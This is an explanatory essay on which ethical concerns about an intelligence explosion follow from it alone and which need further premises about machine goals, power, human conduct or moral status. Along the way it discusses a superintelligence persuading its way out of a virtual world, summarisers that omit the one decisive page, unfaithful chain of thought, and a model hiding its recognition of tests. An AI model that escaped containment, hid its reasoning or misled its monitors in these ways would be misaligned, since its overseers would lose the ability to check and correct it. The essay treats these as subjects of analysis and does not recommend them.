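# Which Ethical Concerns Follow from an Intelligence Explosion Alone, and Which Need Further Assumptions

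## What the intelligence explosion claim says, and what it means for a concern to follow from it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems build better AI systems, those systems build better ones in turn, and machines quickly move far beyond the human level. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual tasks. Writers on the subject have raised many concerns: that people will no longer be able to foresee or control events, that machines will rule them or kill them, that a few people will use machines to rule everyone else, that work will disappear, and that the machines themselves will suffer. Some of these concerns may follow from the explosion alone. Others depend on further assumptions, such as assumptions about the machines' goals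 or how people behave, which are often left out and were literally dropped from the founding text.

### Good's argument and its proviso

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

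That final sentence joins the explosion to a separate condition, that the machine be docile. Good derives the explosion from his definition and one observation about design, but nothing he says before that sentence implies docility. He defined the machine by what it can do, and a machine that outdoes everybody at design might be obedient, deceitful or uninterested in people.

Quotations of Good often leave out his condition that the machine be docile. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers's paper and the most careful version of the argument, quotes Good's passage but stops just before the condition. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI, does the same. An essay on Gizmodo criticises this omission, as well as the omission of the paper's opening statement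 that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

For years, Good had treated the explosion and its outcome as separate matters. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an explosion once a machine could design a better machine. He said the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected machines with the right motivation to offer useful political and economic advice. This advice would be needed because the machines' own success would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, through efficient robots. Both problems would come from machines doing their jobs well, so neither requires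 a hostile machine.

### The argument in steps

Good's version is short enough to hide its assumptions. Chalmers spread it over three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

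Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales were cautious compared with those of other writers on the subject.

Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to brain emulation (the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely) and to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably make AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction is not such a method, because it reliably produces human-level intelligence but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. A learning algorithm is more promising, because engineers can improve it and train for longer.

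The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. Take the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the gap between them. Suppose that any system at least δ more intelligent than its creator can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. Then enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on this supposition, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious way for the thesis to fail. A 10% gain might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the halving continued, there would be no explosion, because the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

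In a later reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher defined a superteacher as a teacher whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, yet the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form can't be what makes the original plausible. A defender has to explain why designing machines differs from teaching people, and the obvious answer is that machines, unlike pupils' brains, have no fixed capacity. That is a factual claim about engineering, and Chalmers accepts that much of his case depends on it.

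Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion and points out that either could occur without the other. To illustrate a speed explosion, suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines do the research, working twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but the example shows how a process could move faster than any human timetable. Chalmers's own argument for a fast intelligence explosion relies on the extra assumption that the machines run on much faster hardware than brains.

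### The same argument without the word "intelligence"

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that "intelligence" names a single thing that can be measured across people and machines. Chalmers answers them with a version of the claim that doesn't use the word. It uses a capacity G, such as programming ability, and G′(x), the highest level of G in any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, people must be able to build something with more G than they have. Second, among the systems descended from that one, an advantage in G must bring at least the same proportional advantage in G′. For example, if one system has 10% more G than another, the best system it can build must have at least 10% more G than the best the other can build.

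The explosion then follows by arithmetic. Let AI₀ be us, AI₁ a system we build with more G than ours, and δ now the ratio of its G to ours. AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, AI₂ can do the same for AI₃, and after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, G grows a hundredfold within 49 generations, and the conditions need to hold only for that long.

So far the argument describes an explosion only in G, and few people worry about programming ability in itself. Chalmers therefore adds a capacity H that people do care about, and assumes that a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H. His summary is "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation", where manifestation means that the systems use their capacities.

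Discussions of ethics usually give the middle term too little attention. Chalmers's examples of H include doing science, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Whether each of these rises with G is a separate question, and he finds the link easier to believe for science than for happiness. He notes that a weaker link would be enough, such as one between G and the ability to build happy systems, rather than between G and happiness itself. An explosion that ends in superintelligence, as defined above, already includes the correlation for almost all intellectual tasks. It doesn't include factories, armies, bank accounts or any particular set of aims.

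### Who keeps the loop going

The derivation doesn't depend on what kind of thing does the building. Chalmers says the creator of the first greater-than-human machine may be "human or artificial". The argument therefore covers two cases that popular accounts tend to merge: a machine redesigning itself, and AI systems doing the work of AI researchers while people choose the problems, check the results and decide what to build next. The second case is one form of automated AI research, a term that also covers research nobody directs. Both cases could produce the same steep rise in machine intelligence, but they differ in whether a person can refuse to go ahead at each step. How far AI companies have already moved toward either is a disputed empirical question.

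Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one that would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Chalmers calls this sort of obstacle a defeater, meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to continue, or a desire not to. People might lose interest in building more intelligent machines, or forbid it. The machines might decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an explosion. A single machine that greatly valued making better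 machines might overcome these defeaters if it came first, but other machines might restrain it if it came later.

A commentary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the qualification about defeaters makes Chalmers's argument empty. If a defeater is anything people or nature could do to prevent an explosion, then he has claimed only that an explosion will happen unless something stops it. The commentary responds to a talk, and Chalmers's paper has an answer. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater under his definition, because they would show that the capacity was never there and that the argument was wrong. But the objection shows how modest his conclusion is. Chalmers argues that the capacity will exist. The claim that an explosion *will happen* (the explosion claim) also requires that no defeater prevents it.

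The explosion claim therefore assumes that somebody, human or machine, wants the process to continue and that nobody successfully stops it. This assumption about motives is much weaker than assuming that machines want to harm people or don't care about them. Ordinary rivalry could make it true. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to stop the development of machines that could lead to an explosion, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

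### From a fact to a concern

No moral conclusion follows from the explosion claim alone, because it is a claim about what will happen, and moral conclusions don't follow from purely factual premises. For example, to validly infer "something terrible has happened" from "the reservoir is poisoned", we need the added premise that it is bad for people to die, even though that premise is so obvious that nobody bothers to state it.

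Strictly speaking, then, no ethical concern follows from an intelligence explosion alone. A more useful reading also allows ordinary value premises, which are moral assumptions that almost everyone accepts, such as that mass death is bad. On this reading, a concern follows from the explosion alone if it follows from the explosion claim and ordinary value premises. Anything else an argument needs is a further premise.

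This raises the question of which values count as ordinary. Chalmers, who says that people facing an explosion are "uncertain about both facts and values", offers some easy cases. Ending disease and poverty would be good, and destroying all sentient life would be bad. His harder cases depend on values that can't be treated as ordinary. If machines replaced humanity altogether, that would plausibly be bad from the standpoint of the people replaced and those who care about them. From a neutral standpoint, he thinks one can argue that it would be good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Most readers will find that conclusion repellent, and they may be right. But any argument that replacing humanity with flourishing machines would be good, or that it would be bad, relies on a contested view about value, and the person making the argument should list that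 view among the premises.

### Further premises, and how to find them

To test whether a concern needs a further premise, we can assume the explosion happens, deny that premise, and check whether there is still reason to expect the harm, or at least to think it likely enough to plan for. If there isn't, the argument depended on that premise. A concern that remains whichever further premise we deny follows from the explosion and ordinary values. Logical possibility is not enough, because almost any harm is logically possible with or without superintelligence.

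Four kinds of premise are worth denying. The most discussed kind, about machine goals, includes misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, and two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could in principle have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. The sand-counter, for example, has a reason to survive so that it can keep counting. Philosophers dispute both theses.

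Premises about machine power concern what machines can do to the world outside the computer. A strong one is that some machine will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Domination also involves power. It can mean actually ruling people against their interests, or merely having unchecked power to interfere with them, even if nobody ever uses it.

Another kind of premise is about human conduct, such as that companies will cut corners, that governments will race, or that owners will keep the gains. Some concerns also need a premise about moral status, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake. For example, Chalmers considers testing early AI systems inside a simulated world. He writes that switching the simulation off would be a form of genocide if the systems in it are conscious, a concern that doesn't arise if they are not.

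### The test applied to "machines will kill us"

Suppose an intelligence explosion produces superintelligent machines, all with the lasting goal that people live and do well. The fear that machines will kill everyone then has no grounds, even though the explosion is just as large. Chalmers remarks that superintelligent systems that share human values could presumably make the world conform to those values. The fear therefore depends on a premise about the machines' goals as well as on the explosion.

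The argument needs only machines that lack enough concern for people and have some use for what people depend on, even if they bear no malice. Chalmers imagines a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he says that people could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run. Orthogonality makes such machines possible, and instrumental convergence explains why they would have a use for what people depend on.

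The concern also disappears if the machine has indifferent goals but no power, because it has no network connection, no factory and nobody willing to carry out its requests. That lack of power is much harder to believe, though. Chalmers considers sealing a superintelligence inside a virtual world and concludes that if it could communicate with people and wanted to leave, it would persuade someone to let it out. If he is right, power follows closely on superintelligence. But his argument depends on claims about human psychology and about what people would let a machine say to them, which are not part of the definition of an intelligence explosion.

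That step is easy to miss. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human extinction from two premises. These are the orthogonality thesis and what they call the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect "and it would be out of human control". The singularity claim therefore includes the loss of control, which Good had left conditional. Müller and Cannon do explain why the argument needs the orthogonality thesis, which is that an ethical superintelligence would pose no such risk, unless ending humanity is the ethical thing to do. They reject the argument because they think its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

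Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so it is fair to say that machines might kill us rather than that they will. But Bostrom is explicit that orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and that it doesn't show how easy any of them would be to build. Getting from "possible" to "likely enough to plan for" therefore also takes a further premise about machine goals, namely which ones real developers will end up producing, and evidence can bear on that premise.

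The same deaths could happen without misalignment. Chalmers describes a "singularity bomb", a greater-than-human machine whose makers design it to value destroying the planet, or some population, and to create ever more intelligent successors with the same values until the destruction is complete. This machine does exactly what its makers intend, so the argument instead needs a premise about human conduct, that somebody would want such a machine built.

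## The view that rapid self-improvement is a moral problem whatever the machines want

Some writers think that an intelligence explosion would be a moral problem even if every machine had benevolent goals and nobody misused one. They worry that people couldn't foresee what was coming, decide in time, check the machines' work, refuse the risk, or resist whoever ended up with the power. Each of these five worries still needs an assumption besides the explosion, and for some of them that assumption is about the machines' goals.

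### Nobody can foresee a world run by greater minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because a new trait is tested only by whether the animals that have it survive. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Humans might be no better at forecasting a world run by such machines than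 a chimpanzee is at anticipating a stock exchange.

Vinge also had evidence from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do. They had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Vinge said he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity.

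Vinge's opaque wall requires what he calls "strong superhumanity", a mind better than a human one in some deeper way than speed. "Weak superhumanity" is his term for a human-like mind that runs very fast. Such a mind would surprise people by how soon it reached its conclusions, but given enough time they could follow its reasoning. To illustrate the difference, Vinge suggests that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. He says little about what strong superhumanity would be like, only that the difference "appears to be profound".

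Suppose he is right about the wall. Nobody in 1925 could have predicted 2025 either, and few people conclude that twentieth-century science was morally wrong. We can also sometimes predict an outcome without predicting what a cleverer agent will do to reach it. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as he does. But she can predict that she will lose, because she knows he is trying to win. Similarly, people who knew that superintelligent machines wanted them to flourish couldn't say how the machines would bring it about, but they could reasonably expect to flourish.

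The foresight argument therefore needs the premise that people won't know what the machines are trying to do. This is a premise about machine goals, but it is weaker than misalignment because it requires only that nobody can be confident the goals are good. Vinge describes a case where the premise fails and the future is unpredictable but wonderful. If developers could build reliable rules of conduct into a superhuman machine, he writes, the result would be "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". He didn't expect this, because he thought that safe rules would make a machine less able and that competition would favour dangerous machines.

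Ignorance this deep also counts against confident pessimism, because if people must discard their models, they must also discard the ones that forecast disaster.

An intelligence explosion would do some harm even if the machines' good intentions were beyond doubt. People who can't picture the world ten years ahead can't sensibly choose a career or draft a constitution. This harm follows from the explosion alone, as long as its effects reach ordinary life, but it is much smaller than the harm Vinge feared.

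### Fifty years of change during one five-year law

Rapid change can cause problems even when everyone foresees it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

The explosion claim is only about machine intelligence, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use growth rates to argue that smarter machines would make the world change faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends they described in early 2025, running a model of a given ability became about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5 times. Together, these would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. Suppose the trends continue past the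 point where people and machines contribute equally to research, at one unit each. A year later, people would contribute about 1.04 units and machines about 25, so total effort would have grown about thirteenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to lag behind.

To show what such a pace would be like, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had had to decide within 24 hours, they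 would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

Rapid change is also a problem for slow decisions. Suppose a legislature takes five years to get from its first hearing on a new technology to a law in force. If technology changes ten times faster than it does now, those five years will contain fifty years' worth of change at today's pace. It is as if lawmakers had held hearings on the computers of 1975, with no reason to mention the web, smartphones or language models, and their law had taken effect on the computers of 2025.

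This example works only because the legislature stays slow. If hearings, elections and human thought also ran ten times faster, the same history would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point, and they argue that people are the hard part to speed up. Speeding up technology alone is then much like slowing people down, and they compare it to living through all the inventions of the last century while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

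If technology runs *a* times faster than now and institutions run *b* times faster, an institutional process that now takes *L* years will span *L* × *a*/*b* years' worth of technological change at today's pace. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, a five-year process spans fifty years of change. If *b* rises to 5, it spans ten, and if *b* reaches 10, it spans five, as it does today.

A natural objection is that AI would also raise *b*, since machines that invent things could also draft bills, digest thousands of consultation responses and work out deals between rival parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. They want people to start building such tools now, and governments to remove the bureaucracy that would keep officials from using them. But they argue that good decisions would still depend on the pace of human thought and institutional timetables. People have also learned which institutions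 work by trying them over whole lifetimes, which would be too slow. Some of the challenges would arrive before there was an aligned superintelligence to help with them, and some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, work only if adopted in advance. Rivals have a reason to sign such an agreement while none of them knows who will win, but the eventual winner has much less reason to.

Their answer is convincing about the limits of human brains but less convincing about legislative timetables. Legislation doesn't have to take five years, and frightened parliaments pass emergency laws in days. But people will still need time to understand a proposal and decide on it. A government could avoid that delay too by letting machines decide, but whether that is wise depends on the machines' goals, so the government would have to make an assumption about them. A government that keeps people in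 charge doesn't need that assumption, but it will fall behind the machines.

The time argument therefore needs the premise that people will keep making the important decisions and can't make them nearly as fast as technology changes. Most of us will find that easy to believe. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, evidently does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that accelerated progress would bring distinctive problems and that people should prepare for them. They say plainly that they aren't claiming it would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

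### More text than people can read

The same mismatch in speed would affect the people who supervise AI research. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much text a laboratory full of automated researchers would produce and how much of it people could read. He counts the output in tokens, the units in which language models read and write, each roughly three-quarters of an English word.

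- One AI agent produces about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents produce 10⁷. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives 8.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 10¹² a day.
- One person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 600,000 words. A thousand such readers manage 6 × 10⁸ words a week, which is 8.6 × 10⁷, or about 10⁸, a day.

The machines write about 10,000 times more than the people can read. Converting tokens into words only lowers the ratio to about 7,500, and using fewer agents doesn't help much. On these figures, it would take about 750 full-time readers to keep up with a single agent, because the agent writes as fast as 180 people read and runs 24 hours a day.

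Lermen expects the gap to widen. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, the ratio would rise from about 10⁴ in September 2026 to about 10⁶ in September 2030.

But people may not need to read everything, and they never have. The director of a laboratory with five hundred scientists reads reports, asks questions and looks closely at anything odd. Lermen considers an automated equivalent, in which software condenses the agents' work into short summaries, or cheap monitors pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. A person would then see something like one page for every 10,000 the agents wrote.

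Random sampling is another option, which is very good at finding common faults but nearly useless for finding one decisive fault. If one document in a thousand contains some fault, reviewers who read 10,000 documents at random should find about ten faulty ones, and their chance of finding none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If a single document among a hundred million contains the fault, the same reviewers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. To find such a rare fault, people need something that reads every document and reports honestly.

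Lermen doubts that they can count on having it. Developers can scan a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But models don't always write down the reasoning they actually use, and some researchers are building systems that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. Testing the finished system is also hard. Engineers can score whether a new system writes better code, but they have no comparable score for honesty, and a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's measurements of its Mythos model, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, while its written output mentioned this in only about 1%. People also stop double-checking once the first few results are right.

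The volume of output matters much less if all 10,000 agents sincerely try to tell their supervisors whatever the supervisors would want to know, because the agents then pick out the important pages themselves. They might still share a mistake that none of them notices and build it into the next generation. That is a real danger, and faster research makes it worse, but large human organisations already face it and have ways of reducing it, such as asking independent teams to repeat the work. The frightening case is a summary that leaves out the only page that matters, and unless this happens by chance, some machine must have a reason to leave that page out.

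Lermen's estimate shows that people can't read everything the agents produce. This leads to a loss of oversight only if we also assume that nobody will have a summariser they can trust. That assumption is largely about the machines' goals and how well developers can verify them. Lermen nearly concedes this when he notes that alignment research is itself trying to produce a reliable automated overseer. His estimate also has little to do with rising intelligence, since ten thousand agents working nonstop would produce more than people could read even if none of them ever improved.

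### Risking everyone's life without asking

People who can't foresee, slow down or check a process might at least expect to be asked before it starts. The best-known demand for this is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

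The two conditions are separate, and only the second is about consent. If scientists all agreed that superintelligence was safe but most of the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay in place. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, states the complaint about consent in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026): "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

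The argument is that a few companies are exposing everyone to a risk of death or some other irreversible loss. Exposing people to such a risk without their agreement is wrong unless the risk is negligible. People haven't agreed, so the companies are acting wrongly.

The exception for negligible risks is necessary because without it the rule would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives past a school, for example, exposes strangers to a tiny risk of death without asking them. With the exception, the argument works only if the risk is more than negligible, and the explosion claim doesn't establish that. The risk has to come from misaligned machines, people who use obedient machines to do harm, or something else that could go irreversibly wrong.

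The consent argument requires much less confidence in those premises than a prediction of disaster does. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that things will go well rejects the prediction but still believes that developers are taking a one-in-twenty risk with everyone's life. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, defends it by arguing that the developers themselves say their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

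Very small risks are a less clear case. If the chance of killing everyone were 1 in 10,000, each individual would face a risk that many people would take without much thought, but the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800,000. Whether the risk is negligible depends on which of these figures matters. People haven't had to settle that question in everyday life, because ordinary risks, such as driving past a school, don't endanger the whole species.

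Many of the people taking this risk agree that it isn't negligible. *Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that there is "a real risk" of AI abilities accelerating beyond anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't commit anyone to using those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

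These employees base their argument on competition, not consent. They say each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem in its title. If they are right, one company stopping might not lower the risk at all, because its rivals would carry on. That is a fair excuse for not stopping alone, but not for failing to ask governments for rules that bind everyone. The signatories have now started asking governments for help.

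Amodei comes closest to the consent argument in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His main reason for slowing down is that self-improvement, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. But he adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. The *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further and demands a say in whether anyone builds the technology at all. Amodei also points out that laws take time, so he urges companies to set standards together in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also call on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Such an agreement might make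 everyone safer, but the companies that impose the risk would still be deciding without a vote from the people who bear it.

A company can try to answer the consent argument by shrinking the risk until nobody's permission is needed. Amodei expresses roughly this hope in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" and that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

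Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks this offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He uses the example of six more generations of models, over which the waiting periods would total 84 days. Amodei fairly calls the measure a small first step and an experiment, but no public could deliberate and reach a decision in that time.

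Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and patients who died during a slowdown wouldn't have consented to it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, favour preparing to slow down, but warn that slowing down could deprive people of new cures and other large benefits. To answer this objection, a defender of the consent argument has to hold that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. Most people believe this in everyday cases, but it is harder to be sure of when millions of lives are at stake either way.

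Finally, the argument depends on a premise about human conduct, that developers go ahead without asking the public. If a well-informed world had voted overwhelmingly to take the risk, this objection would be much weaker, even though the explosion would be just as large. Nothing like that has happened. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, as Hardin reports, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which counts everyone with no opinion as an opponent. The 64% figure is a better guide, but it comes from a single country and from an organisation that campaigns on the subject.

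### The kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even if everyone had agreed and the superintelligence turned out to be kind, the result would still be a disaster. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people are lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Most writers on the subject ask how to make sure the owner is friendly, but Sparrow objects to people being kept as pets at all.

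He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends a republican account of freedom. On this account, you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects, so it need not be random or cruel. A slave is therefore dominated even if his master never gives an order. Paying taxes in a working democracy doesn't make a citizen dominated, because citizens can contest the tax and, in the last resort, remove the government.

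Sparrow considers several ways a friendly superintelligence might escape the charge. It might interfere only when that served people's interests, but a benevolent dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. It might consult people before it acted, but nothing would compel it to keep consulting them or to heed their answer. Its makers might guarantee that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it did want to, and that on the republican view this capacity is what matters. People would be free only if the machine were unable to act against them, presumably because its design prevented it from forming the wish. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and he wonders whether a thing with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent at all. He concludes that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, concern for freedom gives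 strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

The philosopher Morgan Luck argues that if even the best outcome is bad, nobody needs to calculate the odds of the others. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), he compares the situation to boarding a plane when the best you can hope for is a hijacking that everyone survives.

Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God instead of the machine. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people couldn't overrule or remove him. Sparrow has already said that benevolence is not enough, so by the same reasoning people should want God not to exist. Anyone who would be glad if a good God existed, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also rejects the suggestion that hardwired limits rule out agency. You are presumably incapable of wanting to torture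 a child for fun, but you are still an agent.

An obvious reply to Luck is that God is good by definition, while a machine's goodness would depend on engineers who might have made a mistake. This is a sensible reason to fear the machine more, but it concerns how likely the machine is to behave badly, so it relies on the premise about machine goals that the argument from domination was meant to avoid. If Sparrow appeals to capacity alone, Luck's parallel holds. The parallel casts doubt on the claim that being unfree in this sense, even if the machine never interferes, is bad enough to outweigh everything the machine might do for people. It doesn't show that people under a kind superintelligence would be free.

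That claim depends on the value premise. On the rival account, negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody stops you, so a superintelligence that never interfered would take away no freedom. Sparrow thinks this account is too influential in modern culture. Nearly everyone agrees with him about the slave and the kind master, so his premise isn't eccentric, but it is more disputable than an ordinary value premise.

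The argument also works only if the superintelligence is an agent. In a later definition that Luck quotes, Pettit refers to the ability to interfere *intentionally*, so a flood can ruin your plans without dominating you. A superintelligence that only answered questions and had no aims of its own wouldn't dominate anyone either, although its owners might well use it to dominate people. An intelligence explosion could produce either kind of machine.

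The remaining premise is that the machine has power over people, which isn't part of the definition of superintelligence. The argument requires this power, but not a decisive strategic advantage over every rival. Even if several superintelligences kept one another in check, people would still be subject to their power unless people controlled at least one of them. Sparrow doesn't argue for this premise. He calls it "an article of faith" in the literature on superintelligence that a superintelligent machine could defeat human attempts to limit its power, and he accepts the claim for the sake of argument.

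## The view that loss of human control follows by default

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence would have power over people. Other writers argue that it would, and that it would probably have no concern for them. They conclude that an intelligence explosion would bring catastrophe unless people took specific steps to prevent it. Nick Bostrom has defended versions of this argument since 2003, most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state the bleakest version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

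Leaving aside differences of detail, the argument runs:

1. An intelligence explosion occurs.
2. One system gains a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals.
3. That system's final goals are not ones people could accept, unless somebody makes them so.
4. Those goals give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference.
5. People stand in the way, because they need the same resources and might interfere.

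Therefore, unless somebody gives the system acceptable goals, people lose control of their future and probably die.

Writers draw this conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), John Danaher sets out Bostrom's reasoning and quotes a passage in which the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, "could easily" have alien goals and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources. These tentative premises show only that extinction could happen, which is all Danaher concludes. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, takes the central thesis to be that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion.

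Saying that humans will lose control by default means that they will lose it unless someone prevents it, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will lose it. Nearly every developer intends to give machines acceptable goals, so anyone who predicts catastrophe must also claim that developers will try and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim, at least for machines built with current methods.

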